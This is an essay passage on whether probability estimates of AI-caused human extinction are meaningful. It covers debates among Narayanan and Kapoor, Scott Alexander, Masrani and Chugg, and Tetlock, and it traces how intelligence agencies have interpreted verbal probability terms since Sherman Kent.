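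By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had worked out the burden of proof in more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible (such as a company whose model a criminal misuses), or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. The justification must be stronger still when more than one of these applies. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they don't say how likely a harm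 has to be to justify it.

The two sides have found policies they can both support without agreeing on the probability. In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with several people behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They jointly favored independent audits, transparency from AI developers and a stop to unmonitored recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress toward it for early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Measuring progress in this way is close to what Hickman asked for in 2024, when she wrote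 that extinction forecasting helps policymakers largely by identifying the precursors to a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of p(doom) matters less.

### Logic and evidence in the replies

Some of the replies are matters of logic, and a reader can accept or reject them without any data:

- A probability can be subjective and still be legitimate (Shapira). Narayanan and Kapoor agree.
- "Unknowable" does not mean "low" (Byrnes).
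- Someone who calls a risk negligible has already made a forecast (Hickman).
- Numbers let other people find contradictions that words would hide, as the cyberattack example does by accident.

Others depend on facts:

| Reply | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Biases may push estimates down as well as up (Byrnes) | Estimates from people who did not choose to work on AI or forecasting, after they have studied the question |
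| People who forecast AI progress well understand AI risk better (Hickman) | Signs that skill carries over from capabilities to their consequences |
| Changes in a crowd's estimate are informative (Hickman) | Repeated surveys with the same wording and similar participants |
| Tracking beliefs about extinction improves policy debate (Karger) | Cases in which officials argued or decided better because they had the numbers |
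| Rough estimates lead to better ones, as with nuclear reactors | Parts of the risk from AI that someone can measure separately |

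## Whether an event that happens once can have a probability

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (March 2024) responds to people who accept only long-run frequencies as probabilities, an objection he complained of having to answer repeatedly. They argue that anyone who gives a 45% chance of people landing on Mars by 2050 has made the number up, because nobody can rerun those years to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept Alexander's defense of probabilities for one-off events.

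### Alexander's defense

Alexander starts from ordinary language. Nobody objects when a space agency's expert calls a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", even if she has no formal model. But trips by 2050 to Pluto and to the Andromeda galaxy are also very unlikely, and the Andromeda trip would require new physics. She needs more words to distinguish these cases, and people disagree about what such words mean. Whole percentages give her about a hundred terms in an order everybody already knows. For AI extinction even these are too coarse, since 0.38% and one in a million both round to zero, so forecasters have to use decimals or odds.

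Alexander then defends the numbers on practical grounds. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, might tell a client that Joe Biden has a 17% chance of being impeached. The team's forecasts are well calibrated. Other good forecasters would independently arrive at a similar figure, and the figure would change with the news. An oil trader who relied on such figures would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees only a metaphysical reason not to call this number the chance of impeachment. He says anyone who still objects can call it a "shmrobability", as long as they use it the same way.

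Alexander gives three shmrobabilities of his own: 17% for the impeachment, 66% for a Mars landing before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100. He wants readers to treat all three exactly like probability estimates. But the reasons for treating the impeachment figure that way mostly don't apply to an extinction estimate. Nobody can check an extinction estimate's calibration or find out who would have gained by relying on it, and forecasters don't converge on one. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A forecaster can revise an extinction estimate sensibly in response to news, but beyond that the only reason to think it is a good number is the forecaster's skill at other questions.

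Some people complain that a probability is a substitute for reasoning. Alexander answers that it is the result of reasoning, which may be careful or careless. Citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, he says, is a way of pointing to Bengio's arguments, much as someone might point out that climatologists believe in global warming. That is a fair description of how people use the number, but climatologists largely agree with one another, while AI experts argue for estimates as different as 0.25% and 12%, so the reader still has to judge their arguments.

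Alexander also concedes that AI is harder to model than rockets or Congress. He says people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars, and hold those more lightly than a forecast of tomorrow's rain. He still thinks a number is the best way to state a lightly held opinion, because the alternative is to say that something is a little likely, but not very likely, but more likely than that.

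### Three coins

If a forecaster can hold one 50% lightly and another firmly, the number alone does not tell a listener which is which. Alexander makes this point himself with three examples:

- a fair coin;
- a coin that someone suspects is biased, without knowing toward which side;
- an unknown process, perhaps a die, a roulette wheel or a US presidential election, whose outcomes he has sorted into two bins and arbitrarily labeled "heads" and "tails".

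The probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin, which the observer knows a great deal about, and for the unknown process, which the observer knows almost nothing about. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of knowledge behind it. He compares it to the word "no", which correctly answers both whether vaccines cause autism and whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support the first answer, while the second rests on nobody ever having suggested a link. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a "no" can ask that separately.

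Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, answer Alexander point by point in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They call it "insane" that 50% should mean both that outcomes are "equally likely" and that the speaker has no idea.

A Bayesian can tell the cases apart by asking how each 50% would change after a few results. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favored side 80% of the time. For the unknown process, suppose that results are independent and that every long-run rate of heads from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance that the next result is heads is then:

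| | At the start | After one heads | After five heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Biased coin | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| Unknown process | 50% | 67% | 86% |

Seeing one heads raises the chance that the coin favors heads from 50% to 80%, so the chance of heads on the next flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%.

The three cases are the same for someone who must bet on the next toss, but they differ for someone who can wait. A gambler who watches one toss before choosing a side of an even $100 bet gains nothing if the coin is fair, but can expect to win $36 if it is biased. Officials can often wait too, or pay for research before they commit, so they have a practical reason to ask how much an estimate might change and what would change it. Alexander dismisses demands for "meta-probabilities", or probabilities about probabilities, as ill-defined outside toy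 examples. But a forecaster can answer the officials' question with ordinary conditional forecasts, like Hickman's about a cyberattack on the power grid.

### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

Alexander goes further and claims that someone with "zero knowledge" about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. This is a version of the principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favor any of them.

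If someone gives every possibility the same probability, the answer depends on how they list the possibilities. If they list two, that AI destroys humanity or that it doesn't, each gets 50%. If they list three, that AI destroys humanity, does lasting harm short of that, or does neither, extinction gets 33%. If the three are that AI destroys humanity on purpose, destroys it by accident, or doesn't destroy it, extinction gets 67%. A person who knows nothing has no reason to prefer one of these lists. Giving 50% to every yes-or-no question doesn't solve the problem, because extinction in the 2030s, in the 2040s and in the 2050s would each get 50%. Those probabilities add up to 150%, even though at most one of the events can happen.

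Alexander's unknown process avoids this problem only because of the way he labeled it. Say that one of the two bins comes up with probability r, and that he was equally likely to call either bin "heads". The chance of heads is then

½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½

whatever r is. The 50% comes from something the observer knows, namely that the labels are arbitrary. Nobody handed out the labels "extinction" and "survival" by tossing a coin, so the example gives no support to 50% for AI.

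One Bayesian response, which Alexander gives, is that nobody has zero knowledge. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted for eons. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. This is a good answer, and it means he could drop the claim about 50% without losing anything else in the essay. It leaves open how much weight each of these facts deserves.

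Another response is that strong evidence makes the starting point less important. Suppose three people start at 33%, 50% and 67%, then see evidence they agree is a thousand times more likely if AI will not cause extinction. Their estimates become about 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2%, which is closer agreement than the XPT's forecasters reached. But evidence that strong is scarce for AI extinction, and someone who listed more possibilities could have started at a probability far from these three.

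Starting points meant to express ignorance also cause trouble in everyday statistics. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) that they tend to produce conclusions that are too strong. His example is a sociologist who found a link between parents' attractiveness and the sex of their children in survey data. An analyst who starts by treating large and small effects as equally plausible will take the link seriously, while one who knows that the proportion of girls barely varies between groups of parents will suspect chance. The second analyst is less confident because of this added knowledge, so assuming ignorance is less cautious than it appears.

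Some Bayesians would rather state a range, and someone who knew nothing could say "between 0 and 100%". This avoids the problem of lists, but new information can turn a precise probability into a vague one, an effect called dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) examines this effect. In an example it borrows from Gelman, a boxer fights a wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. Nobody has any idea who will win the fight, so the boxer's chance w could be anything from 0 to 1. A witness then reveals only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Beforehand these two combinations had probabilities of w/2 and (1 − w)/2, which add up to ½. The chance of heads is therefore now (w/2) ÷ ½, or w. The witness's true report has changed it from exactly 50% to "anything from 0 to 100%". Someone who had given the boxer 50% would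 still give heads 50%. Stating a range is more candid about ignorance, but an official can do little with one this wide.

### Allegedly unique events

Alexander's list of things people know about AI raises the question of which past cases to count. In the best-known answer to the claim that some events have no precedent, Tetlock argues that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that almost any event has something in common with earlier ones. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, would have been the first of its kind, but it would also have belonged to familiar classes such as failed negotiations. Tetlock extends the argument to shocks such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

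Tetlock also has evidence from forecasters' track records. In a 2019 80,000 Hours interview, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, he says he has heard "from extremely smart people" that nobody can put probabilities on events like Brexit because they are unique. He responds by grouping all the events that such people call unique into a set of "allegedly unique events" and checking how well forecasters do on them. Over hundreds of these events, the best forecasters were fairly well calibrated, year after year. Tetlock infers that the events may not have been so unique.

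This is strong evidence against the view that no one-off political event can have a useful probability. It is weaker evidence about AI extinction, because his collection is itself a reference class, and the dispute is about whether AI extinction belongs in it. IARPA also tried to exclude very unlikely events from the tournament, and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that there are sound statistical reasons to expect methods like theirs to help less as events become rarer.

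Different reference classes can also give different probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is never a clearly correct class and that analysts choose by intuition. For Iraq's weapons in 2003, the base rate ranged from 4% to 17% depending on the class. The choice could matter far more for AI. If AI is treated as one more technology, and every rate of extinction is considered equally likely at the start, then after n technologies that haven't wiped out humanity, the chance that the next one will is 1/(n + 2). Counting a hundred major technologies gives about 1%, while counting ten thousand inventions gives 0.01%. Alexander warns against this kind of count because AI is not a typical technology, but without it the estimate has to rest mostly on judgment.

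When past cases give little help, forecasters can list the ways an event could happen. Tetlock told a class at Edge about a question on whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people read this as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The best forecasters listed the ways polonium could have got into the body, of which an Israeli assassination was only one, and put the chance on the high side of "maybe". The investigators found polonium. Forecasters can break AI extinction into possible routes in the same way, though no test will show whether they weighed the routes correctly.

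### The Popperian objection

Masrani and Chugg reject the whole approach. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold ideas and then try to refute them. Masrani works on Bayesian methods in machine learning and accepts them where there is something to count or simulate. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a letter in his exchange with a defender of Bayesian reasoning, he objects to putting numbers on beliefs without such data.

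Masrani argues that a single event has no objective probability because there is nothing to measure. The next ten years will happen once, and the two Koreas will either go to war in that time or not. Forecasting scores don't change this, in his view, because they measure the forecaster. In 2019 Alexander got 31 of his 37 predictions at 80% confidence right, and 16 of his 17 at 90%. Masrani says this shows how far to trust Alexander's feeling of certainty, and that Alexander could have learned the same thing without waiting a year by answering a few hundred questions from a pub quiz book.

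A Bayesian can agree that the scores describe the forecaster and still find them useful, just as people test a thermometer in ice water so that they can rely on its later readings. If events to which Alexander gives 80% keep happening about 80% of the time, then his 80% on a new question of the same sort is information about that question, whether or not the event has an objective probability. Masrani still has a point, because AI extinction is very different from the questions on which anyone has tested forecasters, and good calibration on those questions may not carry over to it.

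In a comment collected in *All of ben_chugg's Comments + Replies*, Chugg writes that he would rather judge people's arguments directly than defer to "the authority of past performance". That works for readers who can follow the arguments, but a minister with one afternoon and two advisers who disagree may have little besides past performance to go on.

Masrani also complains that people use numbers in place of arguments. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the view among experts that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert and that he puts the chance at 0.00001%. In his example, a heckler then shouts that the true chance is more than a thousand times one half. Masrani says nobody has learned anything from this exchange, because anyone can make up a number and defend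 it this way. The rules of probability exclude the heckler's figure, since no probability can exceed 100%, but they allow both Ord's and Masrani's. Evidence can still favor one of those two, and on a similar question even the skeptics in the follow-up to the XPT gave estimates far closer to Ord's figure than to Masrani's.

Masrani is most skeptical of forecasts that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. People can forecast the return of Halley's comet because it doesn't depend on what they learn in the meantime. Thomas Malthus predicted mass starvation but could not foresee the discoveries that would prevent it, and Masrani puts superintelligent AI in the same category as Malthus's famine. This is a serious difficulty for anyone forecasting how people would control an AI that doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't rule out every forecast about discoveries. Drug companies plan around the share of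 compounds they expect to pass trials without knowing which ones will, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI milestones. Those forecasters can learn from earlier trials and milestones, while forecasters of extinction have no such record to use.

Masrani recommends replacing probabilities with a méthod of inventing options, criticizing them as hard as possible and choosing the one that survives. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether he could go part-time or take a leave of absence instead. He applies the same method to one of Alexander's older examples, in which a president learns that a flying saucer is about to land. Alexander thinks a president who alerts the military but not the banana plantations must believe that an attack is likelier than a request for bananas. Masrani thinks the president has simply noticed that alerting the plantations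 would accomplish nothing. Masrani's first inclination about AI was to do nothing, but he writes in the letter that Alexander and Yudkowsky, among others, successfully criticized that option.

The best Bayesian answer is that criticism often fails to narrow the options to one. Pandemics, nuclear war and AI may all remain reasons to act, and a government still has to divide its budget among them. Tetlock told the Edge class that nobody can prepare for everything, so people have to set priorities, which involves probabilities. He and his coauthors later asked what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. An argument that a pandemic was possible would have been equally sound at 1% and at 10%.

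Bayesians add that a person's degrees of belief should be consistent with one another. Someone who gives a 60% chance to war and a 60% chance to no war, and bets accordingly, will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if war comes and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. They will have spent $1.20 on tickets that pay exactly $1 in total. Masrani replies that such arguments apply to perfectly rational agents, who don't exist. But an ordinary person who made these bets would lose the same 20 cents. The argument can't establish whether the chance of war is 5% or 50%, since a person can hold either belief consistently.

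Alexander and Tetlock are therefore right that a probability for a one-off event is meaningful. It states a degree of belief that other people can compare with their own and check for consistency. The critics of 2024 had largely granted this, and they object to the quality of the estimates. They cite work by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can justify different decisions, depending on how much confidence each deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction estimates do badly on two of the three tests of confidence in that work, because they lack a sound basis in evidence and reasonable opinions about them vary widely.

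## How people misread words such as "likely" and "fair chance"

Officials who distrust estimates of AI extinction risk still have to describe the risk, even if they only call it remote. Forecasters argue that a number would work better than a word, because people understand words for chance in very different ways. This argument holds even if the number is a poor estimate, as long as "2%" gives listeners a better idea of what the speaker believes than "unlikely" does. Most of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies, which have argued about this since the early Cold War.

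### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow. The agencies concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the text. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant.

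Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board what they had meant. They had approved the same sentence, but their answers ran from a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance. This was the 29th estimate in five months, and Kent wondered whether the Board had really agreed on any of the others.

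Kent published this account 13 years later, so the exact odds depend on his memory. The estimate's wording is documented, because the agencies quoted it when they reviewed the estimate in *NIE 29/1* (May 1951). They reported that the Soviet allies had become better able to attack without warning, and that recent developments gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. A reader could not tell from this whether the agencies now thought an attack was more likely, or by how much.

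The invasion did not happen. Nobody can score "serious possibility" against that outcome, but the Board members' estimates could have been scored if they had written down numbers. The member at 20% would have earned a Brier score of 0.04, Kent (at 65%) 0.42, and the member at 80% 0.64, where lower scores are better.

### A "fair chance" in Cuba

Ten years later the CIA was planning to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. On 3 February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara an evaluation of the plan. They concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success" (the text is in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*). Friedman writes in *War and Chance* that senior officials repeatedly cited this judgment in the following weeks as they debated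 whether to go ahead. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April, and Castro's forces defeated them within days.

The Joint Chiefs' evaluation of the Bay of Pigs plan gives no odds. According to Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, Friedman told an audience that the Joint Chiefs had avoided the phrase "a three-out-of-ten chance" and written "fair chance" instead. Someone who wanted the plan to go ahead could easily have read "fair chance" as better than even. Friedman added that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, believed unclear communication about the odds had led to the defeat. But Dulles had a reason to blame the wording, because his own agency had planned the landing.

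The phrase also came from only one of the evaluation's seventeen conclusions. The Joint Chiefs called the arrangements for supplying the force "marginal at best". They warned that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or reinforcements, and that their information about the exiles' fighting ability was second- or thirdhand. They were also judging an earlier plan, which had the force landing near the town of Trinidad. An official who read the whole document would have found plainly worded reasons for doubt, though a short favorable phrase is easier to repeat in a meeting.

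A number would have left another ambiguity. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* describes the "fair chance" as depending on significant local support for the invaders within two days, a condition missing from the Joint Chiefs' own sentence. Suppose such support had a 50% chance of appearing and the invasion was bound to fail without it. If "three in ten" meant the chance of success with local support, the overall chance was 15%. A probability is clear only if everyone knows what event it refers to, and people who exchange figures for p(doom) often don't specify the event.

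### Kent's table

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem by giving words fixed meanings. They first matched eleven phrases to eleven probabilities, then decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt had five:

| Phrase | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
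| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent noticed that a phrase could leave the wrong impression even when people had agreed on its definition. A 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but calling it "improbable" will probably make it sound less worrying than the writer intended.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a false precision. They liked expressions such as "may well", which give only a rough idea of the odds. Kent thought their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and won't notice a writer's careful choice between "probable" and "almost certain". He gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. Other specialists used the same words differently. Analysts of aerial photographs said "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable".

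Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", without modifiers, for important events whose likelihood they could not estimate. But he complained that the people who commissioned estimates would not accept "It is impossible to estimate" as an answer and would threaten to ask someone who knew less.

This supports the forecasters' premise that somebody will offer an estimate of AI risk even if no good one is available. It also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because Kent campaigned for clear odds but still thought some questions should not be given them. His table offers no way to decide whether AI extinction is one of those questions.

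### Testing readers

Kent had asked only a handful of colleagues what they meant. In a 1977 handbook, Scott Barclay and others described a test of 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read a series of sentences that were identical except for the phrase expressing probability, and gave a percentage for each. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on the other phrases. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) made the test well known among analysts. The test was small, and the officers saw only single sentences.

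Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* also describes an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" and said he meant a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped him write the article thought the chance was about 80%, although both had believed they agreed. Heuer had the opposite experience. He and a colleague argued for months over whether a secret source was "probably" genuine or "probably" under hostile control, and stopped when they compared numbers and found that each gave his own view a chance of "at least" 51%.

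Heuer thought readers interpret a vague phrase to fit what they already believe. If a report says there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the American embassy in Cairo, an ambassador who already thinks the chance is one in a hundred may do very little, while one who thinks it is one in four may do a lot. Both can feel the report supports them.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this kind of reading on statements by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines "likely" as a chance above 66% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. In one experiment, readers' best guesses averaged 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", only ten points apart. Readers' interpretations also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, as Heuer would have expected.

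Printing the numbers beside the words helped, but most guesses still fell outside the IPCC's range. Readers gave a best guess inside the range 21% of the time when they saw only the words, 19% when they could look up the definitions in a table, and 30% when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. The IPCC's overlapping definitions may be one reason for these low figures, since an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

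Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence agencies' current definitions, which do not overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and assigned them at random to four groups. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

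The researchers then compared each reader's range with the official one. If "very unlikely" officially means 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) out of the 19 that they cover together (1 to 20), an overlap of 53%. The averages were:

| What readers saw | Overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
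| Words with a pop-up definition | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The links and pop-ups had little effect because fewer than half of the people given them used them. An agency that defines its terms in an appendix can therefore expect most readers to keep guessing what those terms mean.

The result for brackets is less impressive than it looks, because those readers could answer correctly by copying the numbers. Even so, 18% of their best guesses fell outside the range they had just read. The experiment shows that readers can work out what a writer believes better from numbers than from words alone. It doesn't show whether the belief was right, and the officially defined ranges in these sentences came nowhere near probabilities as small as 0.38%.

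Some evidence suggests that people understand these phrases roughly as intended. Wintle and colleagues also asked people what the phrases meant to them outside any report, and the average answers matched the official definitions fairly well. They cite a study by David Mandel in which readers understood the nine terms of a Canadian intelligence unit roughly as the unit intended. But an average can be close to the official meaning while many individuals are far from it, so a minister deciding what to do about AI could still misread a phrase.

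### Words for unlikely things

Words convey probability least reliably for events like extinction caused by AI, a catastrophe that most forecasters consider unlikely. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, readers' best guesses varied much more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely". The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was about 21 percentage points for the negative phrases and 13 for the positive ones. One possible reason is that people pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, so they get less practice with small chances.

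Readers also interpret a phrase partly by how serious the event is. They may give the same phrase different numbers for the risk of an infection and the risk of death, although it is supposed to describe only probability.

Probability words can also suggest what to do. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given both phrases the same probability. A company could likewise say there is "some possibility" of controlling a superintelligent AI while its critics call this "quite uncertain", and the two sides would sound opposed even if they gave the same odds.

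### How people react to numbers

People can agree on a number and disagree about whether it is large. When Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, the word "optimist" surprised people, but they understood that she put the chance of doom at nearly one in six. The example supports the forecasters' argument that numbers communicate probability clearly. But it also shows that an official can state a probability clearly without conveying what she thinks should follow from it.

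Critics' more serious worry is that a number makes a guess seem more authoritative than it is. A 1976 trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, provided some evidence for this. The agency's leaders thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, analysts could too. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the DIA added percentages to judgments in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the source material.

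The DIA then asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages and said these made them more confident in the agency's judgments, but few liked the letters. From July 1976 the DIA dropped the letters and put percentages on all the major judgments in its regular intelligence notices.

Those 128 replies may overstate the enthusiasm, since people who liked the change had more reason to answer. They liked it because they trusted the judgments more, which is close to what critics fear. The percentages may have made analysts think harder, but they added no evidence. The DIA also dropped the letters, which had shown readers how good the sources were. Someone who quotes a 10% chance of human extinction from AI without saying that it rests mostly on intuition leaves out the same kind of information.

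Kent's office had tried a cruder solution to this problem. It once had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide nuclear material among weapons that did not exist yet. The analysts feared that someone would separate the tables from the written caveats, so they had a red warning printed across the tables against using the figures without the accompanying text. People drop the caveats from an AI extinction estimate just as easily when they repeat it in a headline.

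Familiarity may reduce some resistance to numbers. Members of a Canadian intelligence unit at first worried that percentages would look like scientific measurements, so between 2004 and 2011 the unit wrote its judgments in forms such as "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their estimates. This is one participant's account, and the trial had no comparison group.

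### Numbers and willingness to take risks

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that officials who receive a numerical estimate of AI extinction risk will feel pushed toward drastic measures. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested a related worry in survey experiments with national security professionals. Many people in that field defend vague language because they think precise probabilities would bias whoever uses them.

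The participants who had to make decisions reacted the other way. When given numerical probabilities, they were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. A vague phrase may let people who favor an operation assume that the odds are good, as perhaps happened with "fair chance", while a number makes that harder.

This is good evidence against the idea that numbers by themselves make officials reckless. Its implications for AI are less clear, because the two sides disagree about which action is risky. Someone who fears superintelligence will consider it risky to let a company train a more powerful model, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it risky to restrict development. Wanting more information would at least lead officials toward the research and incident reporting that both sides support.

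The same experiments also support the critics, because using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those who were least accurate. Friedman and colleagues think that training might correct this. Training did help in IARPA's tournament, but those forecasters learned within months how their questions had turned out. People who estimate the risk of extinction from AI can't get that kind of feedback, so an official may perfectly understand an estimate that is overconfident.

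### "Negligible" and "not urgent"

Suppose two officials sign a statement calling the risk of human extinction from AI "negligible". One has in mind one in ten million, and the other 0.5%. With 8 billion people alive, a policy that cut the risk by a tenth would prevent 80 expected deaths on the first official's figure and 4 million on the second's. Like Kent's Board in 1951, the officials have agreed on a word but mean different probabilities by it. They could have discovered this by writing down their numbers before they signed.

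"Negligible" also mixes a probability with a decision, since it means small enough to ignore. A person might ignore a 0.5% chance of losing an umbrella but not a 0.5% chance of a plane crash. If an official gives the probability separately, others can accept the estimate and still argue about whether to ignore the risk.

Fixed vocabularies of the kind Kent wanted would not help much here. His lowest range goes down only to 2%, well above the median superforecaster's 0.38% in the 2022 tournament. The IPCC's scale goes lower, using "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%, but that phrase covers both 0.38% and one in a million, which differ by a factor of 3,800. Readers also tend to interpret the most extreme phrases as less extreme than the writer intended, so someone who means one in a million could leave them thinking of several percent.

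"Not urgent" is harder to interpret because it involves time. Heuer warned about the phrase "at this time" in a report on a possible terrorist attack. He wrote that a 5% chance in the next month could be a 60% chance over a year, which he got by multiplying 5% by 12. If the risk is the same each month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Readers can catch this error only because he gave figures, and his point still holds because 46% is much higher than 5%.

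The effect could be larger for AI. Many people would call a 0.1% chance of extinction per year "not urgent", though it adds up to about 7% over 75 years. An official might use the same phrase because they believe AI capable of causing extinction is at least 30 years away, and another because they think nothing done now would help. Probabilities for particular dates could express the first two meanings. The third is a claim about policy, and would require an estimate of how much difference it makes to act now rather than later.

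An official who took both Kent's advice and the DIA's discarded letters seriously might say that the chance of AI extinction by 2100 is about 1%, that informed people's estimates range from far below 1% to above 10%, and that the evidence for any of these figures is weak. Listeners would then know what the official believed and how weak the evidence was, so they could not mistake the 1% for a measurement. They would still have to decide whether such a weak estimate should affect policy.

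## Whether rough numerical estimates carry information

When an official puts the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%, listeners learn what the official believes. Forecasters claim that listeners can also learn something about the danger itself from such a number, however rough. This claim is harder to defend, and it helps to distinguish whether an estimate is precise, accurate or informative. Precision is how finely someone states it, so 24.566% is more precise than "about 25%". Accuracy is how close estimates come to what happens, which researchers measure by scoring many of them. An estimate is informative if people who use it do better than they would by ignoring it.

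An estimate can be precise without being accurate. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, imagines a forecaster called Omar who puts the chance of a North Korean missile test at 24.566%. Over many questions, events he gives a 5% chance happen as often as events he gives a 15% chance. Since he can't tell 5% from 15%, the last four of his five digits are probably noise.

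An inaccurate estimate can still be informative, depending on what people would have believed without it. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 2% and a forecaster says 10%. Someone who would otherwise have assumed 50% gets closer to the truth by adopting the forecast, while someone who would have assumed 1% gets further away.

An estimate drawn from real data can still be uninformative. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. There are too few deaths for a good trend line, and the extrapolation would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe current AI, not the future AI people are worried about.

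### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Many intelligence officials have doubted that fine distinctions between probabilities mean anything in world politics. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They scored 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions in IARPA's tournament. Then they replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider range, or bin, and scored them again. If Lowenthal was right, the scores should have stayed about the same.

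They chose the bins to match four ways in which US intelligence agencies express uncertainty:

- Two bins, for verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true.
- Three bins, for low, moderate and high confidence.
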